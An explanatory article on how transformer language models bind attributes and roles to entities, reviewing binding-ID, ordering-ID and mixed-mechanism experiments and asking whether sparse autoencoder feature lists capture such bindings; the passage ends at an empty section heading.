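# How transformers bind attributes to entities, and whether feature dictionaries capture the bindings

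## What binding is, and why a list of features can miss it

"Protect Alice from Bob" and "protect Bob from Alice" use the same four words to give opposite instructions. They differ in binding, the representation of which attribute, role or value belongs to which entity. An entity is a thing the text mentions, such as Alice, and an attribute is something the text ascribes to it, such as living in Paris. A role is a slot in a relation, and a filler is the entity that occupies the slot. In the first instruction, Alice fills the role of protected party and Bob fills the role of threat, and the second swaps them. A list of the people and ideas involved is the same for both instructions, so a language model that follows both correctly must represent more than that list.

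The binding problem arises whenever a model has to reason about two or more objects of the same kind, according to *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023). In the paper's standard example, Alice lives in the capital of France, Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model is asked which city Bob lives in. Training can store the fact that Bangkok is Thailand's capital in the model's weights. But Bob is paired with Thailand only in this passage, so the model has to carry that pairing in its activations, the vectors of numbers it computes while processing the text.

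Researchers worried about binding long before language models existed. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, trace the term to neuroscience, where it referred to the problem of explaining how the brain joins a colour, a shape and a texture into one object. In their example, a network with separate features for colour and shape responds to a red apple beside a green pear with "red", "green", "apple" and "pear", and responds the same way to a green apple beside a red pear. This is known as the superposition catastrophe, and Frank Rosenblatt had pointed out a simple form of it by 1961. Greff and colleagues argued that neural networks generalise poorly because they cannot bind flexibly. They attributed this partly to ordinary networks routing information along paths fixed by training. The transformer, the design behind current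 language models, computes some of its routes anew for each input, so binding is at least possible.

### How a transformer stores and moves information

A transformer processes text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For simplicity, let every word be one position. At each position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes the stream after layer ℓ as the starting vector plus every update so far:

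h(ℓ) = h(0) + (the sum of all updates from layers 1 to ℓ)

Two kinds of component make the updates. Feed-forward networks process each position separately, and only attention heads bring in information from other positions. For the stream at "Alice" to reflect the word "protect" just before it, an attention head has to carry that information across.

An attention head works roughly like a lookup table. It multiplies the stream at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) gives the standard formula, with Q, K and V for the stacked queries, keys and values and d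 for the length of a key:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

A key that matches the query well gets most of the weight, so its value dominates the result. The head then writes that result into the current stream, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes. Heads can't read from later positions, so in "protect Alice from Bob" the stream at "Alice" can hold information about "protect" but not about Bob, while the stream at "Bob" can hold information about the whole phrase.

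### A worked example with four numbers

Suppose a model has four directions to work with. Alice is (1,0,0,0), Bob is (0,1,0,0), the role of protected party is (0,0,1,0) and the role of threat is (0,0,0,1). Adding up just the names gives (1,1,0,0) for both instructions, which is plainly no good. An obvious repair is to tag each name with its role before adding:

- Protect Alice from Bob: Alice + protected + Bob + threat = (1,0,1,0) + (0,1,0,1) = (1,1,1,1)
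- Protect Bob from Alice: Alice + threat + Bob + protected = (1,0,0,1) + (0,1,1,0) = (1,1,1,1)

The tags don't help, because the sum doesn't show which tag came with which name. The two sums are the same vector, so no classifier can tell them apart. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck. If each scene is represented by adding a duck vector to a capybara vector, both get the same vector.

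If each name instead keeps its own word position, the vector at "Alice" is (1,0,1,0) under the first instruction and (1,0,0,1) under the second. The third number minus the fourth is +1 when Alice is the protected party and −1 when she is the threat. The same tags that failed earlier work here because separate positions preserve which tags belong together, information that was lost in the sum.

A single vector can also hold the pairing if its directions stand for pairs. If the four coordinates mean Alice-as-protected, Bob-as-protected, Alice-as-threat and Bob-as-threat, the first instruction becomes (1,0,0,1) and the second (0,1,1,0). Wattenberg and Viégas describe a general version, r = Ax + By, in which two different matrices A and B move the vectors x and y into different "slots" before the addition, so that swapping x and y changes the result. They see an inexact parallel with attention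 heads, which also transform information before adding it to the stream. (Another family of schemes multiplies each filler vector by a role vector.) So the model could in principle pack a whole instruction, including its bindings, into the vector at the last word, but it takes experiments to find out whether real models do this.

Slots also create two vectors for Alice, x-Alice and y-Alice. A method that searches for meaningful directions may return both as unrelated features. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features.

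### Three kinds of feature list

The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a popular tool for turning activations into lists. It is a small network that researchers train on a language model's activations, usually at one layer. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write its two halves as

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

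The encoder takes an activation x and returns f(x), which has one number for each feature in the dictionary. There are normally far more features than numbers in x. The function σ keeps the values in f(x) from going negative and sets most of them to zero. A feature is active if its value is above zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂, a weighted sum of the active features' directions. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and the use of many features at once. After training, people or other models label each feature by inspecting the texts on which it is active.

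An SAE processes one activation at a time, so what it delivers is a per-token list, with separate entries for each word position. Analysts often merge these into a pooled list of everything active anywhere in the input. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, define the "signature" of a collection of activations in just this way, as the union of the features active in each. A list of role-filler features differs from both in its entries, each of which stands for one filler in one role. With ideal features for the toy example, the lists look like this:

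| Kind of list | "Protect Alice from Bob" | "Protect Bob from Alice" |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled list | Alice, Bob, protected, threat | Alice, Bob, protected, threat |
| Per-token list | at "Alice": Alice, protected; at "Bob": Bob, threat | at "Bob": Bob, protected; at "Alice": Alice, threat |
| Role-filler features | Alice as protected party, Bob as threat | Bob as protected party, Alice as threat |

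The pooled list of separate names and roles fails outright, but real dictionaries are messier. Bolik and colleagues compared prompts such as "This is a shovel" with versions that put one or more adjectives before the noun, and looked only at the features active on the noun. Typically between 20% and 60% of the bare noun's features disappeared. If adjectives change the list that much, the pooled lists for the two instructions will probably differ in a few entries too, but a difference alone doesn't show who has which role. Someone who notices that a feature is missing must still know that its absence means "Alice is now the threat", and a feature that reliably meant that would in effect be a role-filler feature. The features that disappeared also scored slightly lower on automatic labelling than those that stayed, which Bolik and colleagues treat as weak evidence that current labels describe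 them less well.

A per-token list can separate the instructions if the role features sit at the names, but the reader still has to match entities to attributes. In "Alice lives in Paris, Bob lives in London", Alice, Paris, Bob and London are each listed at a different position, so no single list contains a pair. A person pairs them using the word order of the text, not the features. The model may mark each entity and its attribute with a shared tag (the binding-ID hypothesis), but then the reader has to find the tag at "Alice" and search the other positions for its match. Wattenberg and Viégas warn that such tags could be effectively random from one text to the next. The mechanism works as long as different pairs get clearly different tags, so there might be nothing stable for a dictionary to learn.

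Role-filler features separate the instructions even after pooling, and there is some reason to expect SAEs to learn them unprompted. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can represent these with six features, using "blue" and "square" together for a blue square. A larger one can have a feature for each of the nine combinations, so a blue square needs only one. The training penalty on active features favours the larger dictionary's solution. In the toy example, an encoder row of (1,0,1,0) with a bias of −1.5 detects Alice-and-protected at a word position: it returns 0.5 for that pairing and a negative number, which σ turns into zero, for each of the other three. But when applied to the summed vector (1,1,1,1), the same feature returns 0.5 for both instructions. A feature labelled "Alice as the protected party" can therefore identify her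 role only if the activation it is applied to still distinguishes the two instructions.

The larger difficulty is the number of features. A separate feature for each of a thousand names in each of twenty roles would mean 20,000 features, many for combinations too rare to appear in the text used to train the dictionary. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) judge that one concept for every pairing of a word with a grammatical slot would require a hopelessly large number of concepts. They add that treating the pairs as indivisible hides how they relate to one another. Role-filler features also can't distinguish some sentences. "Protect Alice from Bob and Carol from Dave" and "protect Alice from Dave and Carol from Bob" have identical lists of these features, because in both Alice and Carol are protected parties and Bob and Dave are threats. Separating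 the two requires features for whole relations, such as "Alice protected from Bob", and a thousand names yield 999,000 ordered pairs for this one relation alone.

### Decodable, used and listed

Saying that a model "represents" Alice's role can mean that the role can be decoded from the model's activations, that the model uses it, or that a feature dictionary includes it. These three claims require different kinds of evidence.

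Researchers usually test decodability with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict one property from an activation h. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes it as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where W and b are learned and g turns the scores into a prediction. In the toy example, subtracting the fourth number from the third was a linear probe with weights (0,0,1,−1). *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which introduced its classifiers under that name, stressed that they do not affect the model's training and measure only how well a straight boundary separates the classes. High accuracy therefore shows that the information is present, but it may be left over from earlier processing, with nothing downstream depending on it. The probe may also be detecting something other than what the experimenter had in mind. For example, a probe that seems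 to decode "protected party" at "Alice" might be detecting only that the previous word was "protect".

Low probe accuracy is also hard to interpret. Zhang and McCoy trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers, and every network reached perfect accuracy on the task. But in two of the three network types, linear probes failed to recover the numbers at some positions. The networks clearly encoded the numbers, but in a form that a linear probe could not fully decode.

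To test whether a model uses the information in an activation, an experimenter has to change that activation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes one way to do this. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a destination prompt, replaces a chosen activation with the saved one, and observes how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) uses "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the source and "The Colosseum is in" as the destination. If the patched run answers "Paris", the copied activation was enough to produce that answer in the new context.

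The choice of prompts determines what a patch can show, and the result holds only for the kind of prompts tested. Replacing Alice with Carol would locate where the model keeps the name but reveal little about binding. A better pair is "protect Alice from Bob" and "from Alice protect Bob", in which the names stay at the same positions and only their roles change. If copying the activation at "Alice" from one prompt to the other changes the model's answer about who the threat is, that activation carried role information in a form the model uses. Heimersheim and Nanda also distinguish two directions of patching, which are not equivalent. Copying from a working run into a broken one tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying from a broken run into a working one tests whether it is necessary. If the behaviour needs two components and both are broken, restoring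 only one does nothing, while damaging either one in a working run breaks the behaviour. A mechanism that matches a tag on the entity against a tag on the attribute could easily work this way.

A probe can find a real signal that has little effect on the model's output. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a hypothetical layer that adds to each position a transformed copy of the previous word's vector, so that toxic content appears along one direction for the current word and another for the previous word. A probe trained at the end of a prompt, on some harmless function word, would find the previous-word direction. But the model's next output might depend mainly on the current-word direction, and deleting the previous-word direction would then do little. Wattenberg and Viégas also cite several studies in which the best vector for predicting a behaviour was a poor one for controlling it.

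An SAE feature is a linear readout with a threshold, so an accurately labelled feature for Alice's role implies that the role is decodable, at least roughly. But a role can be decodable without having its own feature. Leask and colleagues took SAEs trained on the small language model GPT-2, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and inserted features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these additions made the reconstructed activations more accurate, which means the smaller dictionary had missed some information entirely. Features in the larger dictionaries were often compounds of other features. One for "Einstein" broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Whether "Alice as the protected party" appears as a feature may therefore depend on the size of the dictionary, so its absence doesn't show that the model failed to bind Alice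 to her role. If the feature does appear, someone would still have to patch it to find out whether the model uses it.

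## The binding-ID experiments of 2023

Feng and Steinhardt edited the activations of two families of open models, Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia, to find out how a model keeps track of which attribute belongs to which entity when the pairing exists only in its prompt. They concluded that these models usually attach an abstract tag, or binding ID, to each entity and a matching tag to its attribute. To answer a question about an entity, the model retrieves the attribute with the matching tag.

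### The task and the hypothesis

Most of the experiments use LLaMA-30b and a task called CAPITALS, from which the earlier example of Alice living in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand was taken. Every name and country is a single token. For each test, Feng and Steinhardt sampled 100 contexts and asked about every person in each. They counted an answer as correct if the right candidate scored higher than the others in that context, after correcting for any general preference for the first or second candidate. With two name-country pairs, random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

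The hypothesis has four steps:

1. For the k-th pair in the text, the model forms an abstract tag k, which doesn't depend on the particular name or country.
2. The activations at the name encode the name and tag k.
3. The activations at the country encode the country and tag k.
4. When a question mentions a name, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches.

Counting starts at zero, so Alice and France get tag 0 and Bob and Thailand get tag 1. The hypothesis also says that nothing else in those activations affects the answer. In particular, the activations at "France" hold no usable trace of Alice. Feng and Steinhardt write the activations at an entity e and an attribute a as Γ_E(e, k) and Γ_A(a, k), and propose that each is a simple sum:

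Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f_E(e) is a vector for the entity, and b_E(k) is the tag vector added to it. The vectors f_A(a) and b_A(k) are the counterparts for the attribute. The two tag vectors in a pair can differ, as long as the model can match b_E(k) with b_A(k).

### Replacing and moving activations

Two predictions of the hypothesis can be tested without knowing what the tags look like. Feng and Steinhardt call the first factorizability. Suppose a second context begins with the statement that Carol lives in the capital of Italy. "Italy" is the first country in that context, so its activations should carry tag 0, as the activations at "France" do in the original context. Copying the activations at "Italy" over those at "France" should therefore make the model answer that Alice lives in Rome. If the activations at "Italy" stored Carol's name instead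 of a neutral tag, the copied country would have no link to Alice.

Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations in every layer at the chosen word and froze those at later words in the context so that the change couldn't spread. (For names they also replaced the next token, which carried some of the binding information.) The model answered as predicted. When they replaced the first person's country, the new country's capital became the likely answer for that person, and the answer for the second person stayed the same. When they replaced both the name and the country of a pair, the model answered a question about the new person with the new country's capital. Asked about the person who had been overwritten, it gave roughly equal probabilities to all the candidate answers.

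The other prediction is position independence. If the model matches tags, the position of the tagged activations in the context shouldn't matter. This is easy to test in LLaMA and Pythia models because they use rotary position embeddings, which apply a word's position when an attention head compares queries with keys, rather than adding it to the residual stream. An experimenter can therefore change an activation's apparent position without changing its contents. Feng and Steinhardt shifted the positions of the two names one step at a time until the names had swapped places, then did the same with the countries. If position had encoded the pairing, a full swap would have reversed the answers.

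Swapping the positions of the names changed almost nothing. Swapping those of the countries had a small effect, because a country moved to a later position became a slightly more likely answer whichever person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias rather than binding information. Rotary embeddings tend to weaken attention to distant words, which would favour the later country, and one can estimate the bias by averaging a country's score over both questions, then subtract it. Their reading seems right, since a preference that is the same for Alice and Bob can't indicate who lives where. But the experimenters moved the activations only after the model had processed the context, so the test shows that the model doesn't use current position to match a name with a country, but not whether it used position or order to create the tags.

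### Swapping the tags

If an activation is the sum of a content vector and a tag vector, subtraction can isolate the tags. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations at the second country over many contexts and subtracted the average at the first country. Both averages cover the same range of countries, so the content cancels and leaves the difference between the two tags:

Δ_A(1) = b_A(1) − b_A(0)

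They estimated this difference from 500 samples and obtained Δ_E(1) for the names in the same way. The difference is enough to change one tag into the other, though the method doesn't give either tag on its own. Adding Δ_A(1) to the activation at "France" gives f_A(France) + b_A(1), which is France with Bob's tag. Subtracting it from the activation at "Thailand" gives Thailand with Alice's tag. After both changes, the model should answer that Alice lives in Bangkok.

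The table shows how often LLaMA-30b still answered according to the original text in Feng and Steinhardt's experiments. The random vectors had the same lengths as the tag differences but random directions.

| Intervention | Asked about the first person | Asked about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the names' tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
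| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors on the countries | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors on the names | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors on both | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Scores near zero mean that the model gave the other person's city almost every time, whereas choosing between the two cities at random would score about 0.5. The swap therefore changed which city the model chose without damaging its ability to answer. The recovery after a double swap shows that the answer depends on which tags match, not on which particular tag a name has. Together, these results show that the model uses the tags, and not just that a probe could decode them.

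The swap also works when the answer takes more reasoning. In one variant, the question adds facts, for example that the person living in Paris likes tan, and then asks for Elizabeth's favourite colour. The larger LLaMA-65b scored 0.73 and 0.79 on the two queries, 0.25 and 0.28 after the countries' tags were swapped, and 0.71 and 0.77 after a double swap. These results are about what a complete swap should produce, even though they look weaker. With two candidate answers, reversing every answer would turn a score of 0.73 into 0.27.

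Feng and Steinhardt also tried sentences that bind three things, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts". Single swaps lowered accuracy to 0.03 or less, and double swaps restored it to at least 0.99. But in each test, one of the three terms was the same in both sentences (both people came from Italy, for example), so the model still had to match only two terms.

### Tags as points in a space

Feng and Steinhardt found that the tags behave like points in a continuous space, where the distance between them matters, rather than like a fixed set of unrelated labels. In LLaMA-13b, they subtracted the tag difference from the second pair, which gave both pairs the same tag and reduced accuracy to chance. They then added a new vector to each pair to see which vectors would restore accuracy. Each vector was a mixture of Δ(1) and Δ(2), the differences between the first tag and the second and third tags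 in contexts with three pairs. Accuracy did not recover when the two pairs received similar mixtures, but it was consistently high when the mixtures were far apart, even if they included negative amounts of a tag difference.

So a model can use tags that it might never produce itself, as long as they are in the right region and far enough apart. Feng and Steinhardt speculated that certain attention heads compare the tags, since the product of a query and a key could measure how close two tags are.

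Later work on newer models supports this. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, gave Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct lists of nine objects in nine boxes and asked where one object was. They compared the query-key interactions for the box whose place in the list matched the object's with those for the other boxes. The difference isolated a subspace of the attention heads' query-key space, usually with two or three dimensions, that responds to matching order. Swapping the keys' components in that subspace between the right box and a wrong one moved some of the attention to the wrong box, while swaps in random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect. Some attention stayed on the right box partly because the heads also matched on the object's identity.

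### Other tasks and other models

Feng and Steinhardt next tested whether tags from one task work in another. They took CAPITALS contexts with three pairs, erased the tags, and inserted tag differences measured either on CAPITALS or on another task. Accuracy was 0.88 with differences from CAPITALS itself, 0.87 with those from a task that lists both people before both countries ("Alice and Bob live in ... respectively"), 0.80 with those from sentences about people's favourite foods, and 0.71 with those from coloured shapes. Random vectors gave 0.31, close to the chance level of 0.33.

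Transfer was weakest on short biographies, at 0.47. Feng and Steinhardt describe it as consistently high, which fits the other tasks better than this one. But they had not expected a method that edits one token to work well on biographies, because the attributes in that task are typically a sentence long.

The transfer results suggest that a model reserves part of its activation space for tags, regardless of subject matter. They are also evidence against Wattenberg and Viégas's concern that tags might be effectively random from one text to the next, because averaging over 500 samples would have cancelled out random tags. At least in these simple tasks, then, a feature dictionary has stable tags to learn.

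Tag swaps worked better in larger models, in both the LLaMA and Pythia families. Feng and Steinhardt took this as a hopeful sign that larger models can have more structured and interpretable representations. Larger models don't necessarily keep track of more pairs, however. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) measured the number of pairs at which recall falls below the midpoint between a model's single-pair accuracy and chance. For five Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the thresholds were 3, 4, 6, 4 and 4 pairs. Capacity did grow with size on a finer measure, which covered only models of up to 3 billion parameters, from several families.

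The mechanism does not require a large model either. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". Swapping the tags flipped the answer in 100% of trials, both in a transformer the size of GPT-2 small and in a network without attention. The rate fell to 44% when each token appeared in only one role during training, which gave the network a shortcut based on token identity. The poor results for small pretrained models may therefore reflect what they learn from ordinary text more than what they can represent.

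### Direct binding

In an appendix, Feng and Steinhardt describe a task for which the hypothesis fails. The model reads two lettered options, "Positive" and "Negative", followed by a film review, and must answer with the letter that matches the review's sentiment. LLaMA-30b couldn't do the task, so they used Tulu-13b, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions.

Both prompts listed "Negative" first, but one labelled it C and "Positive" A, while the other swapped the letters. If the model used binding IDs, the activations at "Negative" should be interchangeable between the prompts, because the word and the tag are the same. But copying only the activations at the end of each option word and at the whitespace after it between the prompts reversed the model's answers almost completely. Those activations must have contained the letter as well as the option, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct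 binding.

Under direct binding, one activation holds both halves of the pair, so a list of the features at "Negative" could in principle include the letter A, whereas under the binding-ID mechanism, no single position in the context provides both halves. This experiment changed both the task and the model, so it is unclear when models use each mechanism.

### The tag as order of mention

The 2023 hypothesis assigns a number to each pair but doesn't specify what the number represents. In the CAPITALS contexts, the first name always goes with the first country, so an item belongs to pair 0 exactly when it comes first among its kind. This is also true in the version that lists both people before both countries. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, argue that the model mainly encodes the order of mention, which they call an ordering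 ID.

Dai and colleagues gave Llama2-7B contexts that list seven objects in seven boxes. A context begins with text like "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and the prompt ends with "Box Z contains the" for the model to complete. They collected the model's activations at the box's letter in this final phrase and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, the activations lined up along one direction in the order the boxes appeared in the text, whatever the boxes' letters or contents.

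To test whether the model uses this direction, Dai and colleagues moved the activation for the first box along it in equal steps. One step changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", two steps changed it to "map", and further steps led to later objects. Some steps repeated or skipped an object, which they explain by saying that each place in the order covers a range of values instead of a single point. Across 1,000 contexts, three steps made the fourth object the most common answer. The method gave similar results on Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

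A word's order and its position usually increase together, so Dai and colleagues separated them. They added filler words at the start of the text, which changed every later word's position but not its order. The coordinate along the direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the amount of filler. In another version, they put a run of "ah"s after the first pair. If the direction encoded position, one step along it should have shifted the model to one of the "ah"s, but the model still shifted to the second object. These results are compatible with position independence, because a model can record the order as it processes the text and keep that record when an experimenter later moves the activations.

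In another control, Dai and colleagues rewrote the contexts to mention the same objects and boxes in the same order without placing any object in a box. The coordinates of the first object and first box, the second object and second box, and so on still correlated almost as strongly as before, so matching coordinates don't show that the text relates an object to a box. But the coordinate does carry some information about pairing. When several objects shared a box, so that the numbers of objects and boxes no longer matched, an object's coordinate still tended to be closer to that of its own box than to those of other boxes.

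Dai and colleagues looked only at activations in the final phrase, so their results don't show how the model records order in the context itself. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) followed ordering IDs from the context to the answer in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one experiment, the right answer was "coffee", the second drink, for the original story and "tea", the first drink, for another story. Copying the activation at the prompt's last token from the other story into the original, at layers 34 to 52, made the model answer "beer", the first drink in the original story. The activation at those layers must therefore have referred to the first drink and not to tea. But *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that order becomes unreliable in the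 middle of longer lists, where models supplement it with other cues.

### What a feature list would show

Suppose an ideal dictionary learned the tags as features, with labels such as "first person" and "second place". If Alice lives in France and Bob in Thailand, the features look like this:

- at "Alice": Alice, first person
- at "France": France, first place
- at "Bob": Bob, second person
- at "Thailand": Thailand, second place

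Swapping the two countries in the text leaves the same eight entries in the pooled list, and even the per-token list at "Alice" is unchanged. At "France", "first place" becomes "second place", but no entry in that list refers to Alice or Bob. To recover the binding, a reader has to match tags across positions and also know that "first person" goes with "first place". A 2024 method called propositional probes automates this kind of matching. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) discusses the method as a way to monitor a model's representation of the world.

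Real labels would probably be less helpful. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) describes binding IDs as "content-independent indices", and a feature for such an index would be active on names, boxes, colours and foods that share only their place in a text. Someone labelling it from examples might write "first item in a list", or might find no pattern.

Order tags help even less with roles. "Protect Alice from Bob" and "from Alice protect Bob" both mention Alice first, so tags that record only order would give each name the same tag in both instructions, even though the roles are reversed. To tell the instructions apart, the model must also connect each name to its role. The 2023 experiments paired people with places and things with properties, and didn't test how the model does that.

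## Later tests: three ways to retrieve a bound word, and a grid of entities and relations

The strongest evidence for a single order-based tag comes from texts with only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that in lists of up to twenty pairs, models also locate the answer by matching the words themselves. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, a later paper by the three researchers who proposed ordering IDs, addresses texts that give each person several attributes. One number per person isn't enough for these texts, because the model must also record that Berlin is where Gary lives and not where he was born.

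### Position, content and pointers

Take the text "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and the question "What does Tim love?" Gur-Arieh and colleagues treat each clause as a group and describe three mechanisms that would lead a model to "tea":

- The positional mechanism works out that Tim is in the fourth group and retrieves the food or drink from the fourth group. This is the ordering ID again.
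- The lexical mechanism keeps the name "Tim" and retrieves the word that goes with it.
- The reflexive mechanism carries a pointer to the word "tea" itself and follows it back to that word in the text.

In the lexical mechanism, attention can get from the name "Tim" to the word "tea" only if the activation at "tea" contains information about Tim. This is possible because "Tim" comes before "tea", but the 2023 hypothesis ruled out any information about Tim there.

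The reflexive mechanism is useful when a question gives the later word of a pair and asks for the earlier one. The answer to "Who loves tea?" is Tim, but the activation at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, which comes later in the text. So when the model reaches "tea" in the text, it stores a pointer to Tim there. When "tea" appears again in the question, the model copies the pointer from the earlier "tea", passes it to the last word of the prompt and follows it to "Tim".

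Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked this route in Google's Gemma 2 2B by blocking attention between chosen words. When they asked what was in a given box and blocked attention from the box's letter in the question to the same letter in the list and the word after it, accuracy fell to 6%. When they named an object and asked for its box, they blocked attention from the object's name to every object and box in the list, and the model still answered 90% of questions correctly. The name alone was nearly enough, as the lexical mechanism predicts.

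### Prompts on which the mechanisms disagree

On an ordinary prompt all three mechanisms give the same answer, so the answer can't show which of them the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore wrote a second prompt with some of the words rearranged: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They took the activation at the last word of this prompt, from the layer just before the model retrieves its answer, and copied it into the run on the original prompt. What the original run then answers depends on what the activation specifies:

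| What the copied activation specifies | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| Second group (positional) | jam |
| The word that goes with Ann (lexical) | ale |
| The word "pie" (reflexive) | pie |
| Nothing that the model uses | tea |

The answer "pie" is ambiguous because the copied activation might contain either the answer itself or a pointer to it. To find out which, the experimenters changed the second prompt so that Ann loves cod, a word missing from the original text. A copied answer should make the model output "cod", while a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to point at. The model did not output "cod". It did when they copied the activation from one layer later, so the model could name a word that the text didn't contain, and the earlier layer must therefore have held a pointer.

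The study covers nine instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It tests all nine on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about who performed which kind of music on which instrument. It tests only Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B on all ten, so the evidence that the pattern holds across subjects comes from two fairly small models.

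### Where the order signal becomes diffuse

With twenty groups in the text, position almost entirely determined the answer when the copied activation specified the first or last group. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers matched none of the three predictions but clustered around the group that the positional mechanism specified. For example, when that was the tenth group, the model might answer from the ninth or eleventh. The order signal in the middle of the list is therefore too diffuse to pick out a single group.

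Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same blur with linear probes. The probes easily recognised activations from the first and last groups but confused those from the middle, and they did worse as the list grew. To separate the effect of the number of groups from that of text length, the researchers padded shorter lists with filler to the length of a twenty-group prompt. The results still depended mainly on the number of groups.

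Which mechanism compensates for the weak order signal depends on where the answer sits in its clause. In the music task, each clause names a person, a kind of music and an instrument, in that order. Models relied more on the reflexive mechanism when the answer was the person and more on the lexical mechanism when it was the instrument. They used both when it was the kind of music. This fits the fact that attention can't draw on later tokens.

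The 20% figure comes from an artificial conflict in which each mechanism specifies a different word, so it doesn't mean that models get most questions about the middle of a list wrong. When the experimenters made the positional mechanism agree with one of the other two, Gemma 2 2B consistently gave the word both mechanisms specified.

A small amount of filler between the groups also made little difference, but about 10,000 tokens of it weakened the lexical mechanism in Gemma 2 2B and made the order signal nearly useless in the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long inputs.

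Ravulapalli and Chadha tested the idea on their own recall task. In seven models, a pair's place in the list predicted which questions the model would get wrong, and adding the overlap between the entities' activation vectors barely improved the prediction. That supports the view that order matters more than overlap. But accuracy was highest for early pairs and didn't rise again at the end of the list. They had put 256 tokens of unrelated text between the list and the question, which may have removed the advantage of the last pairs.

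### How well a mixture fits

Gur-Arieh and colleagues turned these observations into a formula. Let p, l and r be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms specify. The formula gives the candidate answer in group i the score

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r]

The first term is a bell curve centred on group p, and its width σ(p) varies with p so the curve can widen in the middle of the list. A square bracket equals one if the statement inside is true and zero otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of a single group. With twenty groups, the formula has 44 numbers to learn: one weight for the positional mechanism, twenty each for the lexical and reflexive mechanisms, and three numbers for the width of the curve.

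To fit the formula, they ran 150 interventions on Gemma 2 2B for each of the 8,000 combinations of p, l and r in the music task, and averaged the probability the model gave each of the twenty candidates. They used 70% of the combinations to fit the formula and 15% to test it. The table gives the similarity between predicted and actual probabilities, where 1 means identical and 0 means no overlap.

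| Formula | Answer first in clause | Answer in middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, one exact group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

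The version with one exact group represents the older view that models retrieve purely by position, and it does worse than assigning every group the same probability. This comparison is slightly unfair to the older view, because a formula that puts all its probability on one group is penalized heavily when the model answers from a neighboring group. Replacing the exact position with a bell curve removes much of that penalty. Still, no version without all three mechanisms does well for every place in the clause.

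The 95% agreement reported in the abstract compares averaged probabilities, and only among the twenty candidates, so it doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. The formula also adds up the three contributions independently, although the experiments showed some interaction. For example, the lexical signal was stronger when it specified a group near the positional one and weaker when it specified a group near the reflexive one. The good fit suggests that this simplification has little effect on accuracy in this task. On Qwen2.5 7B, the full formula scored between 0.92 and 0.95 across two tasks.

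### Models that rely less on order

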